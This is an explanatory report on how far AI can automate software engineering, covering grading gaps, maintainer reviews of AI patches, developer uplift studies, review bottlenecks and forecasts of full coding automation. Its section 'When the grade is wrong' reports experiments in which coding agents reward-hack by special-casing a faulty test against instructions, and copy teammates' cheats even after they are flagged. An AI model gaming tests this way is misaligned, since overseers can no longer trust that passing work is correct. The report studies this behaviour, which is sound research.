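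Before then, somebody has to grade the work in the environments. Erdil and colleagues named three things that were much harder to grade than whether code passes its tests: how well an agent serves customers who have no full technical specification in mind, whether its code is maintainable, and whether it avoids "trapdoor decisions", which are choices during development that are hard to reverse. Without grades for these, they argued, nobody could know whether an AI was an independent engineer or just a tool that saves engineers time.

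One prediction is that AI will start automating software engineering early and finish late. Computers can check the results of many programming tasks, so AI could take those over first. The remaining tasks involve planning, working with other people and making judgements with incomplete information, and an AI that had mastered those could do most other office work too.

Mechanize sells training environments, so it benefits if AI companies believe that a shortage of them is holding AI back. Its list of gaps is still useful because events since May 2025 provide a rough test of it. Mechanize complained that agents coped badly with long contexts and had overly narrow abilities. Epoch AI has since had an agent work for 19 days without human intervention on one of MirrorCode's largest tasks. Mechanize also complained that most environments didn't support teams of agents. Such teams are now common.

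The gaps in hard-to-grade work have lasted longer. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) reports that models still struggle to work out what users intend, respect unstated constraints, and foresee the long-term consequences of their changes. These weaknesses closely match the list of ungraded qualities from 17 months earlier. Cognition bases this on its experience with Devin, the coding agent it makes, and was also introducing a benchmark designed to measure these weaknesses. But because it sells Devin, it has little reason to exaggerate how often people must step in.

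### Would a maintainer accept the code?

If models learn mainly from tests, their code should pass tests more often than it satisfies the people who maintain it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small check of this, in which an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent passed the maintainers' tests, which it couldn't see, 38% of the time. METR's researchers read 15 of its attempts and judged that none was ready to merge.

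Only four of those 15 attempts had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, and three broke formatting or similar rules. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time a maintainer took for a whole task. Four is a tiny sample, and these projects have unusually strict standards. One more instruction, such as "add documentation", might also have prevented some of the faults.

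METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger and better study. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for three projects in SWE-bench Verified. Most of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and they didn't know which patches were written by people. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. For example, a model with 34% approval gets an adjusted score of 50%.

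Even with this allowance, the maintainers' approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic test score. Without it, the difference was 35 points. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

They rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, as the Mechanize argument predicts. But they rejected others for breaking other code or not fixing the reported problem. These are ordinary bugs, many of which more thorough tests could catch. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write a test for one particular change, so it may fail a good solution that works differently. This probably didn't affect METR's result much, since it found only one such case among the 27 issues it checked.

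Maintainers accepted 68% of the patches that their own projects had once accepted. This makes it harder to train a model on maintainers' decisions, because a grader that copies one maintainer will often disagree with another. Part of the disagreement may come from the set-up, because the maintainers were reviewing old issues without their usual automatic checks.

Neither study shows that training on tests caused the gap. The agents had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. METR also thinks better prompting could resolve many of the remaining problems. The newest model in the larger study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its results are weak evidence of how big the gap is in December 2026. It is also unclear whether the gap was growing. Approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference shrank and lost statistical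 significance when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. The LessWrong forum post *Are LLMs not getting better* argues that approval hadn't risen for over a year, because a flat line fitted METR's figures better than a gently rising one, but five models are too few to settle the question.

### The cost of grading judgement

Lu and colleagues designed FrontierCode, the benchmark with the warning task, to grade what ordinary tests miss. More than 20 open-source developers created its tasks from projects they maintain. One of its checks confirms that the patch leaves unrelated files alone. Another runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail if they detect the fault. A language model also reviews the patch's readability and design against written criteria. A patch that fails any requirement the maintainer considers essential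 scores zero.

Developers can therefore grade maintainability, at least in part, but creating the tasks takes a lot of work. Each task took its creator more than 40 hours, so the first version's 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours, about three years of full-time work for one person. Training would need far more than 150 tasks. The creators also had to try to get a good score with bad code, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, and close the loopholes they found. A model in training would make many more attempts than they did, and reinforcement learning would reward it for exploiting any loophole they had missed.

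Scores have still risen quickly. Wu (2026) of Cognition announced that Claude Fable 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 on the hardest tasks only one day after the benchmark's release in June. Anthropic could hardly have trained Fable 5 for the benchmark in that time, though it may have had similar tasks of its own.

Cognition made the October version of the benchmark harder, with larger changes to bigger codebases and 43% more essential requirements. It also put more emphasis on thoroughness. For example, a request may mention a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, and a good engineer would fix both. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%, so the gap between the two grew from about 10 points to 28. Some models evidently handle larger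 tasks and less complete requests much better than others, but the benchmark changed in too many ways at once to show which change lowered the scores.

### When the grade is wrong

A faulty grader can do worse than fail to teach a skill, because agents may start to treat its mistakes as permission to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed. The instructions told agents not to treat test inputs specially, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could still cheat, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one test. AI researchers call exploiting a flaw in the grading to earn a passing score reward hacking.

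When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of their members' earlier work, and the system automatically labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the shared file was empty and there was nothing to copy, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this mostly to one sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the 68 agents who worked alone and read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 team members who had an empty file and didn't read the sentence.

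Correcting the grade afterwards reduced cheating but didn't prevent it. When the shared file included a note that an audit had overturned the "accepted" label, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, compared with 96% without the note. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat, nearly always labeled "rejected", cheated anyway.

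Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When the shared file carried no labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. After reading one, 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% after the same warning when the cheat had no label.

Vaid also tested whether cheating would spread without any labels. In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment within a single conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an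 accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty file. Most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes.

Agents may have copied the cheat because they took the "accepted" label as permission, and because the cheat passed when every honest solution failed. Both reasons probably contributed, since the labels greatly changed how often agents copied, but many agents also copied rejected cheats.

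The models weren't trained during these experiments, so the results don't test whether models learn best from work that a program can grade. They are better evidence about running a team of agents with automatic checks and nobody watching, where one agent's exploit can spread to the others. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, which MirrorCode already does.

The results also depend heavily on the model. About four-fifths of the agents used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Not all Claude models behave this way. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, and every problem had a test that no honest agent could pass,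 which is presumably rare in ordinary work. Still, a model that reports a broken test can make up for some of the grader's mistakes.

### Could general progress close the gaps?

Some people expect better models to acquire the missing skills without a separate grader for each one. METR took this possibility seriously in 2025. Its agent had made decent but incomplete progress on documentation, testing and code quality, and METR thought these skills might be improving as fast as core programming, but from a lower starting point. Language models might also become good enough at judging work to replace automatic tests in training. METR thought it somewhat unlikely that AI engineers could do without high standards in these areas. They have better short-term memories than people and know more by heart, but tidy, well-documented code becomes more useful as projects grow.

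Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, suggests that the most important lesson of the MirrorCode benchmark may be that agents can learn how an unfamiliar program works just by running it and observing its output. Very capable agents might then learn from the rest of the world in the same way. But most of the world is harder to learn from than a program, which responds immediately, costs almost nothing to run, and gives the same output each time, as often as the agent likes. A dental receptionist giving feedback on new software is slower, more expensive and less consistent, can't be asked as often, and may approve a button but stop using it a week later.

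Erdil and colleagues and people who are more optimistic about general progress all expect models to generalise and eventually learn on the job. Erdil and colleagues think models will first need a large supply of varied and well-graded practice, whereas the optimists think the next few models may manage with much less.

Suppose agents can do 97 of every 100 jobs at Larkfield. The other three are interpreting a vague request from a clinic, choosing how to store bookings for the next ten years, and deciding whether a large change will be hard to maintain. If grading is the main constraint, agents will take over these jobs one at a time, as somebody finds an affordable way to grade each one. The last few per cent will then cost more to automate than the jobs before them, and test scores may reach their maximum years before Larkfield can do without engineers. According to Mechanize, the remaining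 jobs could still be automated quickly once models can learn on the job, but by then AI would be taking over most other office work.

If general capability is enough, agents should be able to do all three jobs at about the same time, perhaps within a model generation or two. Larkfield wouldn't have to wait for anyone to build a simulated dental clinic. The gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers should also shrink with each new model, even on projects unlike anything in its training.

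There is some evidence for both views so far. Fable 5's jump on a day-old benchmark fits the idea that skills carry over to new tasks, while Cognition's October list of weaknesses fits the idea that work without good graders improves last. Outsiders find it hard to tell which view is right because AI companies rarely disclose which environments they train on. If a new model became much better at handling vague requests, it might have improved generally, or its developer might have paid hundreds of people to play vague customers in training.

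## How productive are people working with AI?

As long as people still do some of the work, AI's effect on software depends on how much more they get done with its help. The simplest measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's coding work. At 2x, the same work takes half the time. Researchers could measure uplift by timing programmers with and without AI, but this has become difficult because programmers judge their own speed badly and many no longer want to work without AI.

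### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

The best-known attempt to measure productivity with AI ran from February to June 2025 (METR, 2026). Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, and the developers recorded how long it took. Random assignment prevented them from using AI only for easy tasks, which would have made it look more useful than it was.

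Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

The METR trial had a small sample of sixteen developers. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a post on LessWrong, estimates what repeated trials might find if AI's effect varied between them as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. The likely results ranged from tasks taking 55% less time to 193% more, and the probability of a slowdown was between 66% and 79%. The trial is therefore decent evidence about those developers using early-2025 tools, but weak evidence about programmers in general. Its finding about self-assessment matters more today because much of the later evidence is people's estimates of their own productivity.

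### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers, a coding uplift of about 1.2x, and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown, so neither result clearly shows a speed-up.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

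A trial can miss a large effect if developers leave out even a few tasks. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each without AI but two hours each with it. All ten would take 80 hours without AI and 44 with it, a saving of 45%. If the developer leaves out the two 20-hour tasks, the trial will show no saving.

Unfinished work probably biased the result in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to complete tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest ones, working without AI would look faster than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to turn down unpleasant work.

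The recorded times were also unreliable, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. If one person looks after three agents that run for the same hour, each task takes an hour of elapsed time or 20 minutes of the person's time. METR considers the data only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up had grown since early 2025.

### Three times faster, perhaps twice as useful

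Surveys don't require people to give up AI, but the answers depend heavily on the question. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about their productivity, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working 3x faster with AI. When METR asked about the value of the work instead, the median was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the wording. One version asked respondents how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

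AI can make people much faster without increasing the value they produce by as much, because it changes which tasks they choose. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents, which take one hour each, and pull requests, which take five. The engineer completes four documents and four-fifths of a pull request a day. AI then cuts the time for a pull request to one hour but doesn't speed up documents. If the engineer still splits the day equally, they complete four documents and four pull requests.

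There are three ways to calculate the gain:

| Comparison | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the old day's work | 8 hours without AI, 4.8 with it | 1.67x |
| Value produced in a day | See below | 2.24x |
| Time for the new day's work | 24 hours without AI, 8 with it | 3x |

METR assumes that the engineer needs both kinds of work, so it measures value as the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. This value rises from about 1.79 to 4. The 3x figure is correct for time, but without AI the engineer would never have spent 20 hours on four pull requests. METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if it adds little value and someone does it only because AI has made it quick. An example is an interactive dashboard that a researcher would never have built by hand and that makes little difference to the project.

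If people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their tasks to produce as much value as possible, the value gain lies between the two time gains. But as the 2025 trial showed, people may not know how much AI helps, so the order could sometimes reverse.

The survey answers may also be too high. METR recruited many respondents through its own networks, and only about 2% of the people it emailed outside them replied, so enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. Respondents remembered AI raising the value of their work by 1.3x in March 2025, when METR's trial was finding a slowdown among other programmers. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains of 10x or more on at least two questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

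METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, which may have made them more accurate or just more cautious. Nobody knows how much to subtract from the other groups' answers. The 40-point error came from different people using older tools, so it can't serve as a general correction. Still, forecasters who use uplift as an input would do better to start from the value figures than from the median of 3x.

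### The same task for everyone

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids several of these problems. Every participant had to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that further trains an already trained AI model. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8x.

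Participants couldn't hold back tasks, and none had to work without AI. The models came out only about four months apart, in February and June 2026, so this is a large improvement for one change of model. But the pilot can't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. The method is meant to measure researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output. Researchers normally have to decide whether a script is worth speeding up at all, but METR had already made that decision here. Running time is also easy to measure, which favours agents.

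The 1.8x figure doesn't mean that the Fable 5 group's final script was 1.8 times as fast as the other group's. If most of the easy improvements come early, the extra 3.6 hours may have made little difference to the script's speed.

### More code, slightly more software

These studies followed individuals for a few hours or asked them for estimates. Chen and Stratton looked at whole companies, using records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The August 2026 version of their study covers about 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026.

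Companies adopted AI at different times, partly because security approval, legal checks and small trials took longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton compared changes at each company after adoption with changes over the same period at companies that adopted later or not at all. This comparison is valid if adopters would have changed in the same way as the other companies without AI. The approval process makes that plausible, but a company that bought agents early might also have reorganised its teams in the same month.

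AI assistants, which suggest code as a programmer works, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 9%. The increases in lines of code and pull requests weren't statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These are averages over whole companies, including engineers who hardly used the tools, so regular users may have gained more.

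To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted resolved issues (jobs in a company's tracking system that count as done once the code is running for users) and completed epics (whole projects or features). Neither rose significantly after companies adopted agents, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 12%. Bigger issues don't seem to explain this, because the average time Chen and Stratton predicted an engineer would need per issue did not change.

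They found no significant effect on jobs either. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in companies' total employment, but for the number of engineers they could only rule out a fall of more than 13.8%, so a sizeable loss of engineering jobs remains possible.

Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes a revised version from November, with data up to August 2026 from 655 companies. The estimated effects of agents had grown:

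| Change after adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | Not significant, at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline significant |

Agents may have become more useful during those five months, but the set of companies also changed. In both versions, much of the extra code did not lead to extra finished work.

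The main reason appears to be review. In the November version, pull requests took 56.1% longer to get approved after they were submitted. Changes waited longer for a reviewer, reviewers took longer to read them, and the number of comments per change rose by 38.6%. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, so reviewers may have been catching the additional mistakes before they reached users.

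### Three times the code, the same reviewers

In Chen and Stratton's model of software production, AI affects both how much code engineers produce and how good that code is before review. Review can therefore become a bottleneck because reviewers have more changes to read, or because each change needs more work before they can approve it.

Suppose Larkfield's engineers spend 96 hours a month writing code and have 60 hours for review. Without agents, they write 40 changes a month. Each change takes an hour to read, and one in four needs corrections and a second hour of reading, so review takes an average of 1.25 hours per change. Reviewing all 40 takes 50 of the 60 hours available, so Larkfield ships all of them.

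Agents then triple the rate of coding to 120 changes a month. If the quality stays the same, 60 hours of review is enough for only 48, so Larkfield ships 20% more software and has 72 changes waiting for review at the end of the first month. If half of the new changes need a second reading, the average review time rises to 1.5 hours and Larkfield ships 40 changes, as many as before.

| Situation | Changes written | Review hours | Hours per change | Changes shipped |
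|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 40 | 60 | 1.25 | 40 |
| Coding triples, same quality | 120 | 60 | 1.25 | 48 |
| Coding triples, lower quality | 120 | 60 | 1.5 | 40 |
| A quarter of coding time moves to review | 90 | 84 | 1.5 | 56 |

Larkfield can recover some of the gain by having its engineers write less and review more. Moving a quarter of their coding time to review lets it ship 56 changes. If it divided all 156 hours as well as possible, it would ship about 68, or 1.7 times as many as before it used agents. That is still far below the threefold increase in coding.

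Companies seem to be shifting labour from coding to review. According to Woodruff, the November version estimates that coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%. But not every engineer can review every change. People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, so new hires would not help much until they had learned how the system worked.

### Why the gain shrinks on the way to users

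The Larkfield example assumes that no amount of extra code can make up for missing review. Demirer and colleagues estimated how much extra code can compensate, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted everything from autocomplete to independent agents produced 17.3 times as many lines of code. The ratio was only 2.8 for commits, 2.5 for pull requests, 1.5 for the number of projects they worked on, and 1.3 for releases, the packaged versions that people can install.

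These results fit an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25. This number describes how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another, and a value near zero means hardly at all. In their model, if the amount of code rises by a factor *A* and human effort at the next stage stays fixed, output at that stage rises by

[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *σ* is the elasticity, and *θ* measures how strongly output responds to a small increase in code. When *σ* is 0.25, *ρ* is −3. If we assume for illustration that *θ* is one half, tripling the code raises output by about 24%, while an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. Almost any further improvement after coding has tripled therefore has to come from the human stage. The formula leaves out people's ability to move to that stage, as Larkfield's engineers did, so it exaggerates how tightly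 the human stage limits output in the long run.

More releases don't guarantee more use. Demirer and colleagues found that releases of new apps had increased in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores since mid-2025, but had changed little on the download site SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased on any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also exclude software that companies build for their own use.

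A large rise in the volume of code, such as the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic, doesn't mean that productivity rose by as much.

### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer took ten months to rise from 21.2 a month to 44.3.

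People don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, since the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the company, He and colleagues attributed an increase of about 1.46x to AI. They warn that the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI. Two other estimation methods gave smaller effects, one of which wasn't statistically significant.

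The gains from AI varied widely. The heaviest users produced about three times as many pull requests, while light users gained nothing. This may be because productive people used AI more. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code projects created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase wasn't statistically significant. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests rose only about 1.7x.

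This company paid for AI tools without limits and encouraged people to experiment, so He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. They also had no measure of what the extra code was worth.

### What engineers do all day

With earlier agents, developers watched the work and approved edits as they appeared. Demirer and colleagues describe how a developer can now hand over a whole feature or bug and come back to a finished pull request. Developers then spend more of the day specifying tasks and checking results, and those running several agents also have to remember what each was supposed to do.

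The evidence that engineers spend more time specifying work is weaker than the evidence about review. Harjot Gill, who runs the AI review company CodeRabbit, told Kerner that product managers used to filter ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive. Gill said that review is now the only filter left. If so, some companies now specify less, and reviewers have to decide both whether the code works and whether anyone needed it. Larkfield's reviewers, for example, could spend an afternoon on a feature that no clinic wanted. Gill sells a product for reviewers, but the concern is reasonable.

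Reviewing an agent's code can also be harder than reviewing a colleague's. In the CodeRabbit-sponsored survey Kerner describes, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A colleague can usually explain why they chose a design, but Heumann's team found that an agent's explanations of its choices can't be relied on.

### Can AI do the reviewing?

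If people can't read all the code, a company can have AI review it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Each human reviewer still handled about twice as many changes as before, mostly by approving more of them without comment.

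The share of merged changes that the company had to undo didn't rise, which suggests that the lighter human review let through few faults serious enough to show up quickly. But this measure would miss most design faults. The share of pull requests accepted also stayed fairly steady, but that is weak evidence of quality if reviewers had become easier to satisfy.

By contrast, the human reviews in Chen and Stratton's data were slower and more detailed. Using merged pull requests as a target may explain part of the difference, because it gives reviewers a reason to approve them quickly. Woodruff had argued that most teams turn review into a rubber stamp, but withdrew the claim after reading the larger study. However, companies that pay for Jellyfish may be more careful than most, so it is unclear which response is typical.

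Ng's *At Jellyfish, Turning On AI Code Review Doubled Our PR Throughput* is much more optimistic, though Jellyfish sells a product for measuring the effects of AI tools. It reports that AI review roughly doubled the number of pull requests at Jellyfish, and that the benefit lasted for at least nine months. Reviewers requested 39% fewer changes, and there were 20% fewer bugs per developer. But the pull requests were also 82% smaller than those of developers who didn't use AI review. If the doubling and the 82% describe the same developers, they produced only about a third as much code. Smaller changes are easier to check, so this may still be an improvement, but it isn't a doubling of output.

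An engineer writing for Google Cloud is less hopeful that better AI will be enough. The engineer has watched an agent write a thousand lines of well-documented code by lunchtime. The bottleneck, the engineer says, is now the people who review, test and integrate the code, and better prompts and faster models won't fix that. This prediction seems too strong, since better models should write code that needs fewer corrections. But AI review tools haven't removed the bottleneck so far. According to Woodruff, 79.1% of the companies in Chen and Stratton's November version had adopted such tools, and people still did most of the reviewing.

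Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review keeps improving at its current pace, software output in their model rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4%. Woodruff worries that companies will respond to numbers like these by approving more changes automatically instead of making them smaller and easier to understand. Both policies would shorten approval times, but with automatic approval, a company might not learn for months that nobody had understood a change.

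## When might coding be fully automated?

The AI Futures Project has published some of the most detailed forecasts of when AI will take over coding. They concern its Automated Coder milestone, when an AI company would sooner give up its human software engineers than its AI. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each gave their own range of dates:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by (median) | 90% chance by |
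|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. If a government restricted development or companies agreed to slow down, full automation could come later than all of these dates.

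The forecasts start from the group's AI Futures Model, which projects the growth of effective compute. This is the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result from half the computing power, effective compute doubles. The model includes the extra speed that AI adds to AI research. The forecasters use three methods to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need: extrapolating time horizons, coding uplift and the revenue of AI companies. Each forecaster decides how much weight to give each method and adjusts the result for things the model leaves out.

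### How METR measures time horizons

An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is how long a skilled person takes. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do, so the time horizon isn't how long the AI works.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Training a simple classifier takes a person around 45 minutes, for example. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. After checking for cheating, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, which can be written as

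*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to score above 16 hours. METR gives no precise figure beyond that point because only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The 80% horizon is much shorter. According to gentic.news' *Superforecasters Predicted 3-4h AI Task Horizons by Year-End*, an AI-written news report, skilled forecasters expected the best 80% horizon to reach three to four hours by the end of 2026, but Claude Mythos reached that range in May.

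Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours. Then *β* is 1, and the curve gives a 99% chance of success only on tasks that take a person about 10 minutes or less. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because it would need many more short tasks to measure them accurately, so this is only an illustration. But it shows why a company might still check the work of an agent with a 16-hour horizon.

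The trend has sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By April 2026, Kokotajlo was using a doubling time of four months.

Longer horizons are also harder to measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a January expansion that raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* already called the new set nearly saturated. When critics asked why METR didn't just pay for more long tasks, a METR researcher replied that money wasn't the only obstacle (quoted in *You're gonna need a bigger boat*). The MirrorCode tasks turned out to be less representative than the existing ones, and AI had partly mastered them before they were finished.

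METR's November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities that are growing fast and getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the tests useful.

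### Which horizon would be enough?

Even with perfect measurements, forecasters wouldn't know when to stop extrapolating, because METR's tasks differ from an engineer's job. The tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can grade them. The people who set the human times had no experience with the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. At Larkfield, an engineer who knows the booking system might finish a METR-style "16-hour" job in a day. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

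Estimates of the horizon an Automated Coder would need therefore vary enormously. Kokotajlo asked in December 2025 whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. The table starts from a 4-hour horizon in May 2026, counts 2,000 working hours in a year and assumes a doubling every four months:

| 80% horizon required | Who has suggested it | Doublings | Date |
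|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | A reader of the group's blog | 5.4 | March 2028 |
| 1 year | Kokotajlo, since April 2026 | 9.0 | May 2029 |
| 3 years | Kokotajlo, before April 2026 | 10.6 | November 2029 |
| 125 years | Lifland, in the December 2025 model | 15.9 | September 2031 |

The choice of threshold moves the answer by three and a half years, and there is little evidence for choosing one over another.

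The authors also favour a superexponential trend, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, even without AI speeding up research. They argue that AI will eventually do better than people on tasks of every length. Such an AI would have no finite time horizon, so the trend has to reach infinity at some date. The AI Futures Project reported in December 2025 that switching Kokotajlo's settings to a plain exponential trend delayed the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. With the faster four-month doubling time, the plain exponential trend put it in 2030.

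A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's December post called infinite horizons incoherent, since chess programs are far better than any person yet don't solve infinitely long puzzles. The physicist also argued that someone who spends a quarter of a 40-year career on software engineering does only ten years of it, so an 80% horizon of ten years would already be superhuman. Another reader defended the idea by saying that a field mouse could never do some of the things people do, however long it had, so our horizon measured in mouse time is infinite. Kokotajlo still preferred the superexponential trend, but accepted that an exponential trend with a lower threshold was also a reasonable view. The mouse comparison seems right about what an infinite horizon would mean, but it doesn't show that the trend has to be superexponential for AI to replace programmers.

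### Extrapolating coding uplift

Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate, if somebody had the data. By the following August, extrapolating uplift had become the group's favourite method. The group thinks the uplift at full automation is much less uncertain than the time horizon at full automation, and that a forecast based on uplift depends less on whether growth is superexponential.

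The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one makes sense because an uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help. If *U* is today's uplift, *U*\* is the uplift at full automation, and *d* is the doubling time of uplift minus one, then the wait is

*d* × log₂[(*U*\* − 1) / (*U* − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were an uplift of 2x today, an uplift of 20x at full automation, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one. Uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

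Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Input changed | Doublings needed | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |
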